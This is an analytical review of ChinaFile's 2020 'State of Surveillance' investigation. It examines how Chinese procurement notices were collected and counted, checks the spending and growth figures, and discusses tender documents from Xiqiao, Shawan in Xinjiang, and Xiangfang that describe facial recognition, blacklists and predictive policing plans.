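# ChinaFile's "State of Surveillance": What Chinese Procurement Notices Show About Government Surveillance

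## How ChinaFile collected and selected the procurement notices

"State of Surveillance" is an investigation into the cameras, software and other monitoring equipment that Chinese authorities set out to buy between 2004 and 2020. ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine, published it on 30 October 2020. Jessica Batke, a senior editor at the magazine, and Mareike Ohlberg wrote it. They also published shorter pieces on budgets, equipment and the purchasing agencies, along with some of the tender documents and an account of their method.

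ChinaFile worked from documents because reporting on the ground in China had become so difficult. Its methodology explains that the project involved no first-hand reporting there. ChinaFile relied on procurement notices, the public announcements in which a government or Communist Party office states that it wants to buy something, changes the request, or names the supplier it has chosen. It supplemented these with additional research and discussions with experts. A notice is good evidence of what an office wanted, and an award notice also shows the winner and usually the price. But as ChinaFile concedes in the main article, the notices are not good evidence of what workers later installed or how well it runs.

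### From announcement to award

The notices come from the Chinese Government Procurement Network (CGPN), a website with notices from as early as 2001. A 2017 disclosure circular from China's Ministry of Finance, *财政部关于进一步做好政府采购信息公开工作有关事项的通知*, described the CGPN as the only national website the ministry had designated for publishing procurement notices. Both state and Party offices post there, and ChinaFile uses "government" and "officials" for either.

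A single purchase can have several pages on the site. In *财政部关于做好政府采购信息公开工作的通知* (2015), China's Ministry of Finance set out what buyers must publish at each stage. In an open tender, the buyer first posts an announcement with its name, a short description of the goods, the budget, the conditions for bidders and the deadline. If it then changes the tender documents, it posts a correction. Within two working days of choosing a supplier, it must post the result, including the winner's name, the price, and the main items with their quantities and unit prices. It must also post the contract within two working days of signing, though it may withhold any part that involves state or commercial secrets. If the buyer abandons the purchase, it should post a termination notice giving the reason.

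According to ChinaFile, companies manage the bidding on behalf of local governments. They act as middlemen, post the notices and write the attachments. For example, in a 2019 tender for a surveillance project in Shantou, a city in Guangdong province, a project management company invited bids for the buyer, the Haojiang District Housing and Urban-Rural Development Bureau (2019).

But ChinaFile's description is slightly too general. *中华人民共和国政府采购法实施条例* (2015), the State Council regulation that implements the procurement law, assigns some standard purchases to central procurement bodies and lets buyers handle certain others themselves. Anting Town People's Government used its Shanghai district's procurement centre, not a company, for a more recent video surveillance tender, *安亭镇公共安全视频监控图像联网应用服务项目*. Who drafted the documents matters to anyone reading them for motive. If an agent wrote the attachment,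 a striking phrase in it may be the agent's rather than the buyer's, and the same phrase in two counties' documents may simply have been copied.

The attachments range from contract templates and bidding rules to feasibility studies hundreds of pages long. Some explain at length why the office wants the equipment, but in others the reader has to infer the reason from the technology listed.

### The campaigns that the notices mention

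Many notices justify a purchase by naming a national campaign, so the campaign names were useful search terms. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* describes four.

The nationwide push for video surveillance began in 2003 with Safe Cities, whose stated aims were urban management and public security. Project Skynet grew out of it two years later. It was meant to provide round-the-clock coverage of major districts, streets, schools and business centres, and reportedly had 20 million cameras across 16 provinces and cities. Smart Cities followed in 2012 and added networked sensors and data analysis. Some of that data is used to redirect traffic, as in "smart city" schemes elsewhere, but Chinese officials also wanted it for policing and social control. These three programmes concentrated on urban areas. Project Sharp Eyes, launched in 2015, extended coverage to the countryside and aimed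 to connect rural and urban systems.

The boundaries between these programmes are unclear. ChinaFile describes the Ministry of Public Security as the only overseer of the first three, but Peterson (2020), in *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes that the ministry founded Safe Cities with the science ministry and Skynet with the industry ministry. Peterson also notes that many people in China treat those two names as synonyms, and that Sharp Eyes has projects in Beijing and Guangzhou as well as in villages. ChinaFile found that some notices name two campaigns, and that Skynet and Sharp Eyes notices list much the same equipment. Searching for campaign names is therefore a reasonable way to find surveillance purchases, but the names don't reliably show what type of purchase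 each notice describes.

Sharp Eyes is based on a policy document that nine state and Party bodies issued together on 6 May 2015. Xinhua's *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015) reported its main demands a week later: full camera coverage of key public areas by 2020, footage shared among authorities, and cameras that mostly work around the clock. The nine bodies also wanted every camera network in those areas connected. ChinaFile quotes the document on purposes beyond crime, including "social management" and "safeguarding national security and social stability", and on the failings of existing systems, including poor planning and networks without common standards.

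The name "Sharp Eyes" remained in use after the 2020 deadline. In *上海市公安局长宁分局新一代视频联网设备配套升级改造项目招标需求文件*, a specification with a 2026 project number, the Changning branch of the Shanghai Public Security Bureau asks for a link to the district's "Sharp Eyes platform".

### Two keyword tests

Batke and Ohlberg built the dataset using two lists of keywords. The first covered surveillance of public spaces and included terms for hardware or software, such as "facial recognition camera", and the names of whole programmes, such as Project Sharp Eyes.

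Searching for equipment and campaigns made more sense than searching for manufacturers. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* explains that contracts usually go to third parties that buy the equipment and supply it to the government, so the names of makers such as Hikvision and Dahua seldom appear in initial notices. When they do appear, they are often deep in an attachment. But any word list finds only notices that use its terms, so it could miss a notice for "phase two network equipment" that covers a great many cameras.

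The second list was of buyers, and was meant to cover the parts of government whose job is to monitor people in public. It included the bodies that central planning documents make responsible for surveillance projects, above all the Public Security Bureaus, which are the local police. It also included offices with an explicit monitoring mission, such as the Political and Legal Affairs Commissions (the Party bodies that supervise police, prosecutors and courts) and the petitioning offices, which deal with citizens' complaints. Finally, it included the local state and Party offices that oversee all these bodies.

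A notice had to match both lists to enter the dataset, and the purchaser keyword had to appear in the field for the buyer's name. Without the second condition, a school's tender for door locks could have qualified because its text mentioned the local police. The restriction keeps the dataset close to ChinaFile's research question, but it leaves out agencies that mainly do other work, which ChinaFile says may also be surveilling people.

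The Shantou tender suggests that selecting notices by purchaser can exclude relevant ones. It was a Sharp Eyes project, but the district paid for it from a fund for improving rural living conditions and named it accordingly. A search for the campaign's name would have found the tender, but the purchaser test would probably have excluded it because the buyer was a housing bureau, which is not among the kinds of purchaser that ChinaFile describes.

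The two tests together produced 76,375 notices, dated from 29 June 2004 to 19 May 2020. ChinaFile collected supplemental documents for about 7,000 of them, or 9 percent. It assumes that it missed others, and it probably did, because finance ministry rules have required buyers since 2015 to publish the tender documents no later than the result. The supplemental documents contain most of the explanations, while an ordinary notice may list goods without stating their purpose. A low count for a term, such as a particular kind of tracking software, is therefore weak evidence that few offices wanted it.

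ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* describes two ways of using this material, statistical analysis of the whole dataset and close reading of the attachments. ChinaFile picked its three main case studies for close reading because the documents were unusually detailed. That was sensible, but it means the three places are not a representative sample of Chinese local government. An office that commissions a long study of its surveillance needs may well be keener on surveillance than its neighbours.

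### Awards, places and prices

A first announcement does not prove that a purchase took place, so ChinaFile made a second dataset containing only notices labelled as awarded to a contractor. It holds 22,061 entries, about 29 percent of the larger set. Many of the remaining notices are earlier stages of the same purchases. For others, ChinaFile could not identify an award. The process may have stalled, the buyer may have failed to post the result, or someone may have taken it down afterwards. The narrower dataset is the better basis for statements about purchases, but it omits every completed purchase whose final notice is missing.

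It also gives a picture of who buys. ChinaFile sorted the awarded notices by the words in the purchaser's name:

| Purchaser's name contains | Share of awarded bid notices |
|---|---|
| "Public security" | about 65% |
| "People's government", without "public security" or "urban management" | about 16% |
| "Political and Legal Affairs Commission" | about 7% |
| "Urban management" (street-level enforcement) | about 6% |
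| "Stability maintenance", "comprehensive management" or "petitioning" | 3% |
| "Communist Party" and no other Party-related term | under 1% |
| None of these | 2% |

The police share depends partly on which purchasers are on the list. It would be smaller if the dataset also included schools, hospitals and transport authorities.

To compare places, ChinaFile needed a location for each notice, but there were tens of thousands of titles, too many to read by hand. It compiled official place names from the National Bureau of Statistics, down to the level of villages, and wrote a program to search for them in the titles and the purchasers' names. The program assigned a more specific location where it could, so some notices have only a vague one. The list of place names dates from 2019 and the notices go back to 2004, so counties that changed their names in between may have caused errors. Duplicate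 names could also cause errors, since several Chinese cities have a district called Gulou. ChinaFile gives no error rate for the matching.

A second program extracted prices, but it failed on some notices. Even a correctly extracted price can mislead if a program reads only the budget field. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* cites a notice from Shawan county in Xinjiang that listed a budget of 0 renminbi, while its attachments put the cost at 105.1 million renminbi and assigned it to a public-private partnership.

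For the comparison with local budgets, ChinaFile was stricter. It chose from places that appeared at least 50 times and already had fairly complete prices, aimed for a wide geographic spread, and read individual documents where the program had found no price. This makes the totals for those places more reliable, but the selection favors governments that disclose a lot.

### Missing notices and repeated ones

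ChinaFile could collect only notices that officials had posted and that were still online when it looked. It found that some provinces post diligently and others do not, and it often could not tell whether a place bought little or just published little. For example, recorded spending was low in Fengtai, a district of Beijing. ChinaFile's educated guesses are that Fengtai may already have had enough cameras, that it may have spent less because it has far fewer people than the city ChinaFile compared it with, or that its officials may have kept sensitive purchases off the site.

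The Chinese Ministry of Finance order in force for nearly the whole period, *政府采购信息公告管理办法* (2004), exempted purchases involving state secrets from publication. In 2017 the ministry complained that some offices published late or incompletely.

Another gap may arise because the website has a central site and provincial branches. Under the 2015 rules, the branches had to forward local projects to the central site only if the budget reached 5 million renminbi. ChinaFile's *Methodology* for a later study of public opinion monitoring, by the same authors, states that the dataset for that study excludes provincial-level procurement websites. The surveillance study's methodology describes the source in the same words but does not mention this exclusion. If the surveillance dataset has the same limit, small local purchases after mid-2015, such as a few cameras for a poor county, are more likely to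 be missing than large ones, such as a new platform for a city.

The number of surveillance notices fell at the end of 2019 and the beginning of 2020, but so did the number of notices of every kind on the site, probably in part because of COVID-19. ChinaFile does not interpret this as a sign of a change in surveillance policy.

Other errors push the count up. The large dataset can include the same purchase as an announcement, a correction and an award, so the number of purchases must be lower than the 76,375 notices. ChinaFile tried to remove such repeats from the set of awarded bids but says a small percentage may remain.

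Ambiguous keywords, especially 平安 (*ping'an*), are the other source of overcounting. The term is part of the Chinese name for Safe Cities, but it also means "peaceful" and appears in many place names. If the police bureau in Qinghai province's Ping'an district advertised for office furniture, the district's name would satisfy the first keyword test and the word "police" would satisfy the second. ChinaFile kept the term because dropping it would have excluded many relevant notices.

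ChinaFile narrowed its search when calculating figures. For the budget case studies, it counted a notice only if a keyword appeared in the title, since a word near the bottom of the text may have little to do with the purchase. It also replaced *ping'an* with five longer terms: safe cities (平安城市), safe townships (平安乡镇), safe campuses (平安校园), safe scenic areas (平安景区) and 平安建设, roughly "building safety". These terms exclude the furniture tender, but they also exclude a camera project for a "safe residential compound" (平安小区) unless another keyword catches it. The narrower search therefore removes some false matches but misses some relevant notices. That is a sensible trade-off when adding up money, because a missed notice makes the total too low, and ChinaFile already warns that its figures are probably undercounts.

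### The gap in Xinjiang

Notices are not missing from the dataset at random, so it is skewed as well as incomplete. Only 176 of the 76,375 notices, about 0.2 percent, come from Xinjiang, the north-western region where the government has built an exceptionally invasive system to monitor Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. The build-up there was known to be under way during the years the dataset covers.

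China's 2020 census counted about 25.9 million people in Xinjiang out of 1.41 billion, or 1.8 percent of the population. If notices were proportional to population, about 1,400 would have come from Xinjiang, eight times as many as ChinaFile found. Population is only a rough guide, because the number of notices depends on how many offices buy things and how much they disclose. But the estimate is probably low, because authorities in Xinjiang were buying more surveillance equipment than most.

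ChinaFile thinks it likely that officials deleted notices after news reports had drawn on them, though its main article says they may never have posted some. Some earlier reporting on Xinjiang relied on procurement documents, so at least some were once accessible, which suggests that deletion is part of the explanation. This is still an inference, because the secrecy exemption and the provincial branches of the website could each account for some of the shortfall, and the dataset gives no way to tell these causes apart. In *政府采购信息发布管理办法* (2019), China's Ministry of Finance forbade procurement websites to delete notices without authorisation. The order offers little protection against removal, because it took effect only in March 2020 and leaves room for authorised deletions.

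Individual notices from Xinjiang are still worth reading, and ChinaFile draws heavily on the one from Shawan. But the number of notices is a misleading measure of surveillance there. A map of notices per resident in this dataset would make Xinjiang look like one of the more lightly watched parts of China.

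## What the counts and spending figures show

ChinaFile's main figures come from different sets of notices. Some appear to use the full dataset, and others only the awarded bid notices.

| Finding | Figure | What ChinaFile counted |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in surveillance notices, 2010 to 2019 | nearly 1,900% | Procurement notices, apparently from the full set of 76,375 |
| Counties that bought equipment in 2019 | at least 998 | Awarded bid notices |
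| Value of Sharp Eyes purchases | over 14.3 billion renminbi | Awarded bid notices from 2016 to 2020 that mention the campaign |
| Value of facial recognition purchases | about 8.6 billion renminbi | Notices for the technology, with or without a mention of Sharp Eyes |
| Notices containing "human face" | 1 in 2009, about 350 in 2018, 470 in 2019 | Awarded bid notices |
| Purchasing agencies | over 8,500 | Awarded bid notices |

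### Growth in the number of notices

ChinaFile reports that the number of notices rose by nearly 1,900 percent from 2010 to 2019, which means there were about twenty notices in 2019 for every one in 2010. The average growth rate was just under 40 percent a year. In *In China, is Big Brother everywhere?*, a South China Morning Post article on the findings, Chik wrote that the number rose "by almost 19-fold", which is the same growth, counting only the increase over the 2010 number.

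This is a raw count, and it would mean much less if Chinese offices had started posting more notices of every kind. Dividing each year's surveillance notices by all the notices on the procurement website that year would test this, but ChinaFile's methodology gives no yearly totals. The nearest substitute is in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, for which the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) extracted 2,997,105 contracts from the finance ministry's procurement database for 2013 to 2019, and worked with 410,510 contracts from public security agencies. They do not break these totals down by year, so the growth in surveillance notices still can't be compared with the growth in all notices. But the totals do give a sense of scale. Even if all 22,061 of ChinaFile's awarded notices fell within those seven years, they would equal only about 0.7 percent of all the contracts, or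 about 5 percent of the number from public security agencies.

Total government procurement spending grew by 24.8 percent in 2017 and 11.7 percent in 2018, when it reached 3.59 trillion renminbi, according to finance ministry data in Xinhua's *China's 2018 government procurement up 11.7%* (2019). The number of surveillance notices grew faster than that on average, but the comparison is rough because it sets a count of web pages over nine years against a sum of money over two.

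Changes in disclosure are a bigger worry. Because of rules that China's Ministry of Finance issued in 2015, a purchase that once produced one notice on the site might now produce several. Suppose, for illustration, that the average purchase produced one notice in 2010 and three in 2019. Twenty times as many notices would then mean fewer than seven times as many purchases.

The search may also have favored recent years. Some keywords named campaigns that did not exist in 2010, such as Sharp Eyes, so an ordinary camera purchase could match more keywords in 2019 than in 2010. Older notices also had more time to disappear before ChinaFile collected those still online. The New York Times' *China’s expanding surveillance state* (2022), which drew on more than a hundred thousand bidding documents, reported that such pages often vanish quickly and without warning.

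All of these problems would exaggerate the growth, but they would have to be enormous to account for all of it. Beraja and colleagues also found that government contracts with facial recognition companies increased steadily from 2013. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that surveillance purchases grew a great deal, but not that they grew twentyfold, and still less that the number of cameras did.

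### Where the buyers were and who they were

The county figure avoids some of these difficulties. ChinaFile found that authorities in at least 998 of China's counties, a third of them, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. A purchase that appears twice in the data still adds only one county, and missing notices can only make the total too low. False matches are more of a problem here, because a single award for something unrelated, such as office furniture, can add a county.

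A county that bought a dozen cameras also counts the same in this figure as one that bought an entire new system. The other two thirds of counties were not necessarily without surveillance. Some may have bought their equipment in 2018, which ChinaFile identifies along with 2019 as the peak for purchases, and others may have bought equipment without posting the award.

More than 8,500 agencies appear as purchasers in the awarded notices, an average of between two and three notices each. ChinaFile takes this as evidence of how fragmented the system is, and the number is large enough to support that. But the count may be somewhat inflated. ChinaFile explains that in 2018 the Party dissolved two central bodies involved in surveillance and moved their work into the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission. If local offices reorganised in the same way, one office could be counted twice under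 different names.

State bodies, mainly the police, together account for about 87 percent of the purchasing and Party bodies for roughly 10 percent. ChinaFile describes the police share as a share of "purchasers" and the Party shares as shares of "awarded bid notices", so it's not entirely clear whether the percentages refer to agencies or to notices. Neither would be a share of spending, so an agency that bought one expensive platform could have spent more than dozens of police bureaus that each bought a few cameras.

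The 10 percent figure shows that some Party offices buy their own equipment, but it does not measure the Party's influence over surveillance. Party commissions supervise the police, so a Party body may have considerable say over a system that a police bureau pays for.

### The Sharp Eyes and facial recognition totals

ChinaFile counted more than 14.3 billion renminbi (about US$2.1 billion) in purchases that mention Sharp Eyes. That is about 10 renminbi per person in China over more than four years. Spread evenly over that period, the yearly amount would be less than 0.1 percent of the total government procurement Xinhua reported for 2018.

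The campaign's actual cost was probably higher. ChinaFile has no price for some notices, and some local projects in the campaign may not have used its name. Private financing hides other costs. The Shawan project, for example, had a listed budget of zero but an expected cost of 105.1 million renminbi, or about 500 renminbi per resident in a county of just over 200,000 people.

The spending figures may also be partly overstated, because a contract that mentions Sharp Eyes presumably counts at its full price even if the campaign was only one reason for the purchase. Award notices also give the price the buyer agreed to pay, which may differ from what it eventually paid. These problems seem smaller than the missing prices and notices.

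ChinaFile quotes a five-year plan under which 250 model cities were to allocate 10 billion renminbi to Sharp Eyes from 2016 to 2020. ChinaFile's total is over 40 percent higher, despite its gaps. But that total covers purchases anywhere in China, so it doesn't show that the model cities overspent.

ChinaFile also cites a report by China Digital Times, a US-based news site, that the central government distributed 3.1 billion renminbi to Sharp Eyes projects between the campaign's launch and the end of 2017. The budget article mistakenly converts this to US$463,000 instead of about US$463 million. The central government made substantial contributions, such as 23 million renminbi to the city of Xiamen for video-sharing platforms, but local governments did most of the buying.

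The 8.6 billion renminbi for facial recognition overlaps with the 14.3 billion for Sharp Eyes, because ChinaFile included facial recognition notices whether or not they mentioned the campaign. Adding the two gives 22.9 billion but counts some contracts twice. ChinaFile does not give the size of the overlap, so the combined value can only be placed between 14.3 billion and 22.9 billion.

It is also unclear how much of the 8.6 billion went to facial recognition itself, because a single contract can cover many kinds of equipment. For example, ChinaFile reports that a 2019 notice from Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras but explicitly listed only five as compatible with facial recognition. If ChinaFile counted contracts like this one at full price, most of the money it counted for them went to ordinary cameras.

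The number of notices containing "human face" is better evidence of the trend in facial recognition purchases than of their total. Only one notice contained the phrase in 2009, so a percentage increase from that year would be meaningless, but the count rose by about a third between 2018 and 2019, from about 350 to 470. The count misses many relevant purchases because award notices often say little about the equipment and because, as ChinaFile points out, any camera with a high enough resolution can supply images to facial recognition software.

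Counting contracts by supplier gives a much higher number. Beraja and colleagues matched government contracts with a list of firms that produce facial recognition software, and found 28,023 contracts involving at least one of them. They counted 1,899 in 2014 alone, several times the number of "human face" notices that ChinaFile found for 2019. Part of the difference is that the economists did not limit their count to agencies that monitor the public. Their list of firms also includes hardware makers such as Hikvision, which sell plenty of equipment unrelated to facial recognition. Their count probably overstates facial recognition purchases, and ChinaFile's probably understates them.

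### Comparing Zhoukou and Fengtai

ChinaFile compared recorded surveillance spending with other budgets in seven places to judge how large a burden these purchases were on local finances. Its article discusses two of them: Zhoukou, a city in Henan province that includes several rural counties, and Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The per-resident amounts below are calculated from ChinaFile's figures.

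| 2018 | Zhoukou | Fengtai |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | about 11 million | about 2 million |
| Surveillance purchases | 270 million renminbi | 127 million renminbi |
| Surveillance purchases per resident | about 25 renminbi | about 64 renminbi |
| Education figure | slightly over 270 million renminbi | nearly 6 billion renminbi |
| Education figure per resident | about 25 renminbi | nearly 3,000 renminbi |

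One of ChinaFile's guesses was that Fengtai's total was low because it has fewer residents than Zhoukou. The difference in population more than explains the difference in spending. Fengtai's recorded purchases came to almost half of Zhoukou's, or about two and a half times as much per resident. Some purchases may still be missing from Fengtai's record, but its total gives no particular reason to suspect this.

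The education comparison has a more serious problem. ChinaFile writes that Zhoukou's surveillance purchases almost equalled the city's education budget and were 2.5 times its environmental protection budget. If so, Zhoukou spent about 25 renminbi per resident on education, less than a hundredth of the figure for Fengtai. Beijing is much richer than rural Henan, but not by enough to explain that gap.

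Other figures from Henan make 270 million renminbi look even less plausible as a total for the whole city. Henan Daily's *Henan’s Educational Expenditure Exceeds 240 Billion Yuan Last Year* (2019) put education spending by the province's local governments at 242.9 billion renminbi in 2018. Henan has roughly 100 million people, so Zhoukou's share by population would be close to 27 billion, about a hundred times the figure ChinaFile used. Zhoukou could be far poorer than the provincial average and still spend many times 270 million.

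Another city in the province provides a second check. Pingdingshan Education Bureau's *关于2017年全市教育经费执行情况统计公告* (2018) reported 6.87 billion renminbi in total education funding for 2017 and average public spending of about 4,765 renminbi per primary school pupil. At that rate, 270 million renminbi would pay for about 57,000 primary school pupils and no secondary schools, but a place with 11 million residents has far more children than that.

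The most likely explanation is that ChinaFile used the budget of a single city government bureau, which left out most of what Zhoukou's counties spent on schools. This is an inference, but it fits ChinaFile's description of its source as budget information from "local government bureaus". If it is right, ChinaFile compared surveillance purchases from across Zhoukou with only a small part of the education spending there. On the proportional estimate, surveillance would have cost about 1 percent as much as education. The environmental comparison may have the same problem.

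Fengtai's education figure looks more like a full local total. Surveillance purchases there came to about 2 percent of education spending and 6 percent of what the district's police bureau spent. ChinaFile could not tell how much of the surveillance spending was already in the police budgets, so it treated the two as separate. Its statement that surveillance spending sometimes reached the equivalent of half of a place's public security expenses therefore does not mean that half the police budget went to surveillance.

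### Camera density in Shishan and Chicago

Some notices allow a local estimate of camera numbers, though together they do not give a national total. Officials in Shishan, a town of 330.6 square kilometres in Guangdong province, defined full coverage of key public spaces as 100 cameras per square kilometre, or more than 33,000 cameras. ChinaFile compares this with Chicago, which had 30,000 government-run cameras in 2018, or 50 per square kilometre, and with St. Louis, which had about 2.5 per square kilometre.

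However, Shishan's 100 cameras per square kilometre were planned, while Chicago's 50 were already installed. The Shishan notice sought only "30 percent coverage", which ChinaFile calculates as about 9,900 cameras, or 30 per square kilometre. With only that coverage, Shishan would have fewer government cameras per square kilometre than Chicago, but still about twelve times as many as St. Louis.

In the Shishan notice, "coverage" meant a number of cameras per square kilometre, but ChinaFile found that the definition varied from place to place, so two towns could both report full coverage of their key public spaces and have very different numbers of cameras.

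## What the detailed tender documents say

The counts show how often officials tried to buy surveillance equipment, but only the longer documents explain what they wanted it for. ChinaFile found an extended rationale in several hundred notices, about 1 percent of the dataset at most, and took its three case studies from that group. Batke and Ohlberg believe the larger themes in these documents also hold for the rest of the dataset. That is easy to accept for the equipment, because officials all over the country asked for similar things, but it is partly a guess for the motives.

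### Xiqiao: cameras placed by daily needs

Xiqiao is a township of roughly 300,000 people in Foshan, Guangdong province. In July 2019 its Comprehensive Management, Petitioning, and Stability Maintenance Office, a Party body, invited bids for what it called a "portrait perception network". According to ChinaFile, the office wanted 300 cameras compatible with facial recognition, along with poles, lights and rented fibre-optic cables. Officials there had commissioned more than 1,100 cameras since 2006.

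The plan begins with a theory of society, which Batke and Ohlberg translated in ChinaFile's *Xiqiao Township's Hierarchy of Human Needs*. In the planners' view, society is a collection of individuals and their interactions, and those interactions produce violence, robbery and arson. They concluded that cameras should go where people satisfy their four basic needs (clothing, food, housing and transportation) and five "quality-of-life" needs (culture and education, entertainment, healthcare, finance, and travel). They then matched each need with places, such as restaurants and farmers' markets for food, and banks and pawn shops for finance.

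They also sorted the places by how easily a camera could capture a face there:

| Type of point | Where | Conditions and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Security checks at airports, ports, and train, bus and subway stations | People line up, so a camera gets clear shots one face at a time, and officials learn who has entered or left |
| Key | Entrances and passages in malls, hotels, hospitals, schools and internet cafes | Crowds move freely through wide spaces, and officials want to follow movements within the city |
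| Auxiliary | Crosswalks, sidewalks and entrances to scenic spots | There is often no single way in or out, so cameras extend the coverage where officials see a need |

The theory of needs probably had little effect on where the cameras went. Almost every public place serves one of the nine needs, and there were only 300 cameras to place, so the second test must have mattered more. The plan is for a township, but the text refers to a "city" and mentions airports and subway stations, so it may have been adapted from a general design for cities. If so, the passage is better evidence of how the designers of these systems think than of what worried officials in Xiqiao.

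Officials in neighbouring Shunde took a similar approach to Xiqiao's. In 2018 they planned to collect images of faces at hospitals, schools, transit hubs and businesses. According to their document, national and provincial guidance had helped determine where the cameras would go. Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told ChinaFile that governments elsewhere have the same incentives to monitor people, but that in China "there's no countervailing price to doing so openly".

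### Shawan: a county divided into zones

In 2017, police in Shawan, a county in northern Xinjiang, attached a 200-page feasibility study to a procurement notice. Nearly two thirds of the county's residents are Han, China's majority group, while 18 percent are Kazakh and 5 percent are Uighur.

Shawan had 484 cameras at the time, connected to several separate systems. According to the study, this was too few to meet the central government's 2015 requirements. It proposed a system of 4,791 networked high-definition cameras, or about one for every 42 residents. Xiqiao planned to have 1,400 in total, or about one for every 214 residents.

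Only 70 of Shawan's cameras would have facial recognition, and 50 of those would go in mosques. In ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’*, Darren Byler, who studies the surveillance of Uighurs, puts the county's ethnic minority population at around 72,000. Most of them belong to Muslim groups. So the planners assigned over 70 percent of the facial recognition cameras to mosques, which serve roughly a third of the population. They justified the system partly by the threat of separatism, terrorism and religious extremism.

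The study divides the county into five kinds of unit:

- A circle is a closed ring of monitored entry and exit points, such as highway entrances and railway stations.
- A block is an administrative subdivision, or an area that police can easily seal off because rivers, mountains or tunnels border it.
- A grid is a smaller area within a block. The idea comes from grid management, in which local staff monitor the residents of a small unit and report problems.
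- A line is a highway with camera checkpoints every 3 kilometres in main urban areas, every 5 kilometres in other urban areas and every 15 kilometres elsewhere.
- A spot is a semi-enclosed space near an important building, or a place where people gather or where officials expect trouble.

At 60 kilometres an hour, a driver would therefore pass a checkpoint every 15 minutes in the countryside and every three minutes in the main urban areas.

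The police also wanted access to cameras they did not own. A "societal resource integration platform" would send them footage from hotels, internet cafes, gas stations, schools, hospitals and shops. The study criticized shops, residential compounds and even other government agencies for not installing enough equipment. ChinaFile found requests for the same type of platform in Beijing and four provinces outside Xinjiang.

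Byler reports that the software was supposed to match faces against a list of up to 300,000 targeted people in 0.8 seconds, or 500,000 in one second. Shawan County has just over 200,000 residents, so either list could hold all of them, though that does not mean police planned to list everyone. Technicians could also set the threshold for a match by hand. Lowering it helps police find more of the people they are looking for, but also produces more false alarms.

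### Xiangfang: combining records and predicting violence

In 2017, police in Xiangfang, a district of the north-eastern city of Harbin, planned to expand their Skynet video surveillance. The most ambitious part of the plan was a set of software modules, each of which ChinaFile describes.

The "key person control" module would combine a person's phone information, rail tickets and hotel stays. "Key persons" is an official label for people the authorities single out for special monitoring. A second module would use bank card numbers and transactions to reconstruct a person's international financial connections, and a third would map daily travel so that officers could spot "abnormalities and intervene in advance". A fourth would look for links between people, vehicles or cases, and could connect two people who had stayed at the same hotel or taken the same plane.

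These four modules mostly organise existing records, so the main difficulty would be getting access to them and matching them to the right people. The fifth module was meant to forecast behaviour. Police would train it on case files involving "terrorism and violence", then use it to "classify and make predictions about all people" and identify those who might turn to terrorism or bombings. This is a form of predictive policing, in which software uses past data to estimate who may commit an offence or where one may occur.

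Predicting very rare crimes is difficult even with accurate software. Suppose ten people in a district of one million would commit such a crime. If the software flagged all ten but also wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, police would have a list of about 10,000 people, 99.9 percent of them innocent.

The training data are also a problem. The American Civil Liberties Union, which ChinaFile quotes, warned in 2016 that police statistics mainly record what police respond to and encounter, not all crime. If police watch one group more closely, more of its members will appear in the files, and the software may learn to treat the whole group as dangerous.

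Police continue to seek warning systems. In June 2026, the Pudong branch of the Shanghai Public Security Bureau invited bids for a *警务数字化预警管控系统*, a "digital early-warning and control system" for policing. But the name could refer to anything from crowd alarms to predictions about individuals.

### Requests that recur in other places

Blacklists are a common request. The software compares each face in live video with stored lists and raises an alarm when it finds a match. Police in Luchuan county, in the Guangxi region, wanted up to five lists with a different alarm for each. In July 2019 the Political and Legal Affairs Commission of Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, bought a system that allowed up to 999 lists, each with its own alarm threshold. Separate lists let officials respond differently to, say, a fugitive and a person who has filed complaints against the local government.

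The categories of people to monitor, called "key persons", are broad. One city in Gansu province included former prisoners, drug users, people with serious mental disorders, "key youths" and petitioners. ChinaFile cites the political scientist Jennifer Pan, who describes key persons as would-be protesters and dissidents. Her description fits petitioners better than many of the other groups.

ChinaFile also cites a Guangxi document that covers the elderly, veterans and women of childbearing age as a sign of how loosely officials define a threat. This example is weaker because the document concerns "service and management" and puts the elderly and veterans in a separate category of people who need special care. Their inclusion doesn't show that officials considered them dangerous.

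To help spot outsiders, dozens of notices also required cameras that could detect a car entering an area for the first time. In 2016, officials in one district of Jinan, in Shandong province, wanted the system to text police a warning when this happened. Two Gansu counties asked for daily risk scores for every person on camera, based on signs such as a first visit or entering an area without leaving it. The counties used identical language, so one may have copied the other, or both may have copied a supplier.

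Some police forces outside Xinjiang wanted software to recognise Uighurs. ChinaFile found several such requests in Guangxi and Beijing, and requests to determine ethnicity more generally in Gansu and Chongqing and from the railway police. These findings support earlier New York Times reporting. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) summarised the Times's account of systems that looked exclusively for Uighurs, based on their appearance, and recorded their movements. *‘Automated racism’*, The China Project's summary of the same reporting, provides much stronger evidence than a tender because it describes a system in use. In Sanmenxia, a city in central China, the software checked 500,000 times in one month whether residents were Uighurs.

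WiFi sniffers, which pick up identifying data from phones nearby, appear in requests from Guangdong, Guangxi, Shaanxi, Gansu, Fujian, Beijing and elsewhere. If a sniffer and a camera record the same phone and the same face together several times, police can infer that both belong to one person. A Fujian notice also asked for account information from WeChat, QQ and Taobao, and authorities in Guangxi and Guangdong wanted browsing histories. ChinaFile considers collecting this data technically feasible on some phones because many Chinese apps and browsers had weak encryption or none. It would be harder with well-encrypted apps, or with phones that regularly change the identifier they broadcast.

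These requests came from many parts of China, but the examples don't show what share of local governments made them, because ChinaFile gives few counts for individual functions and most notices contain too little detail for reliable counts.

### How different is Xinjiang?

ChinaFile argues that surveillance in Xinjiang uses largely the same means as elsewhere in China, and that the crucial difference is who the authorities target. Elsewhere they concentrate on people such as suspected criminals, potential dissidents and newcomers, while in Xinjiang they target all members of particular ethnic and religious groups. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch took a similar view in a 2019 article in the NZ Herald, calling Xinjiang a "more extreme, more intrusive example" of Chinese mass surveillance, with systems designed to target Muslims.

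The Shawan study supports much of this argument. Apart from the mosques and the language about terrorism, much of the plan could have come from another province. The study refers to national requirements and divides territory into geographic units, as officials in Fujian, Jiangxi and Jiangsu did.

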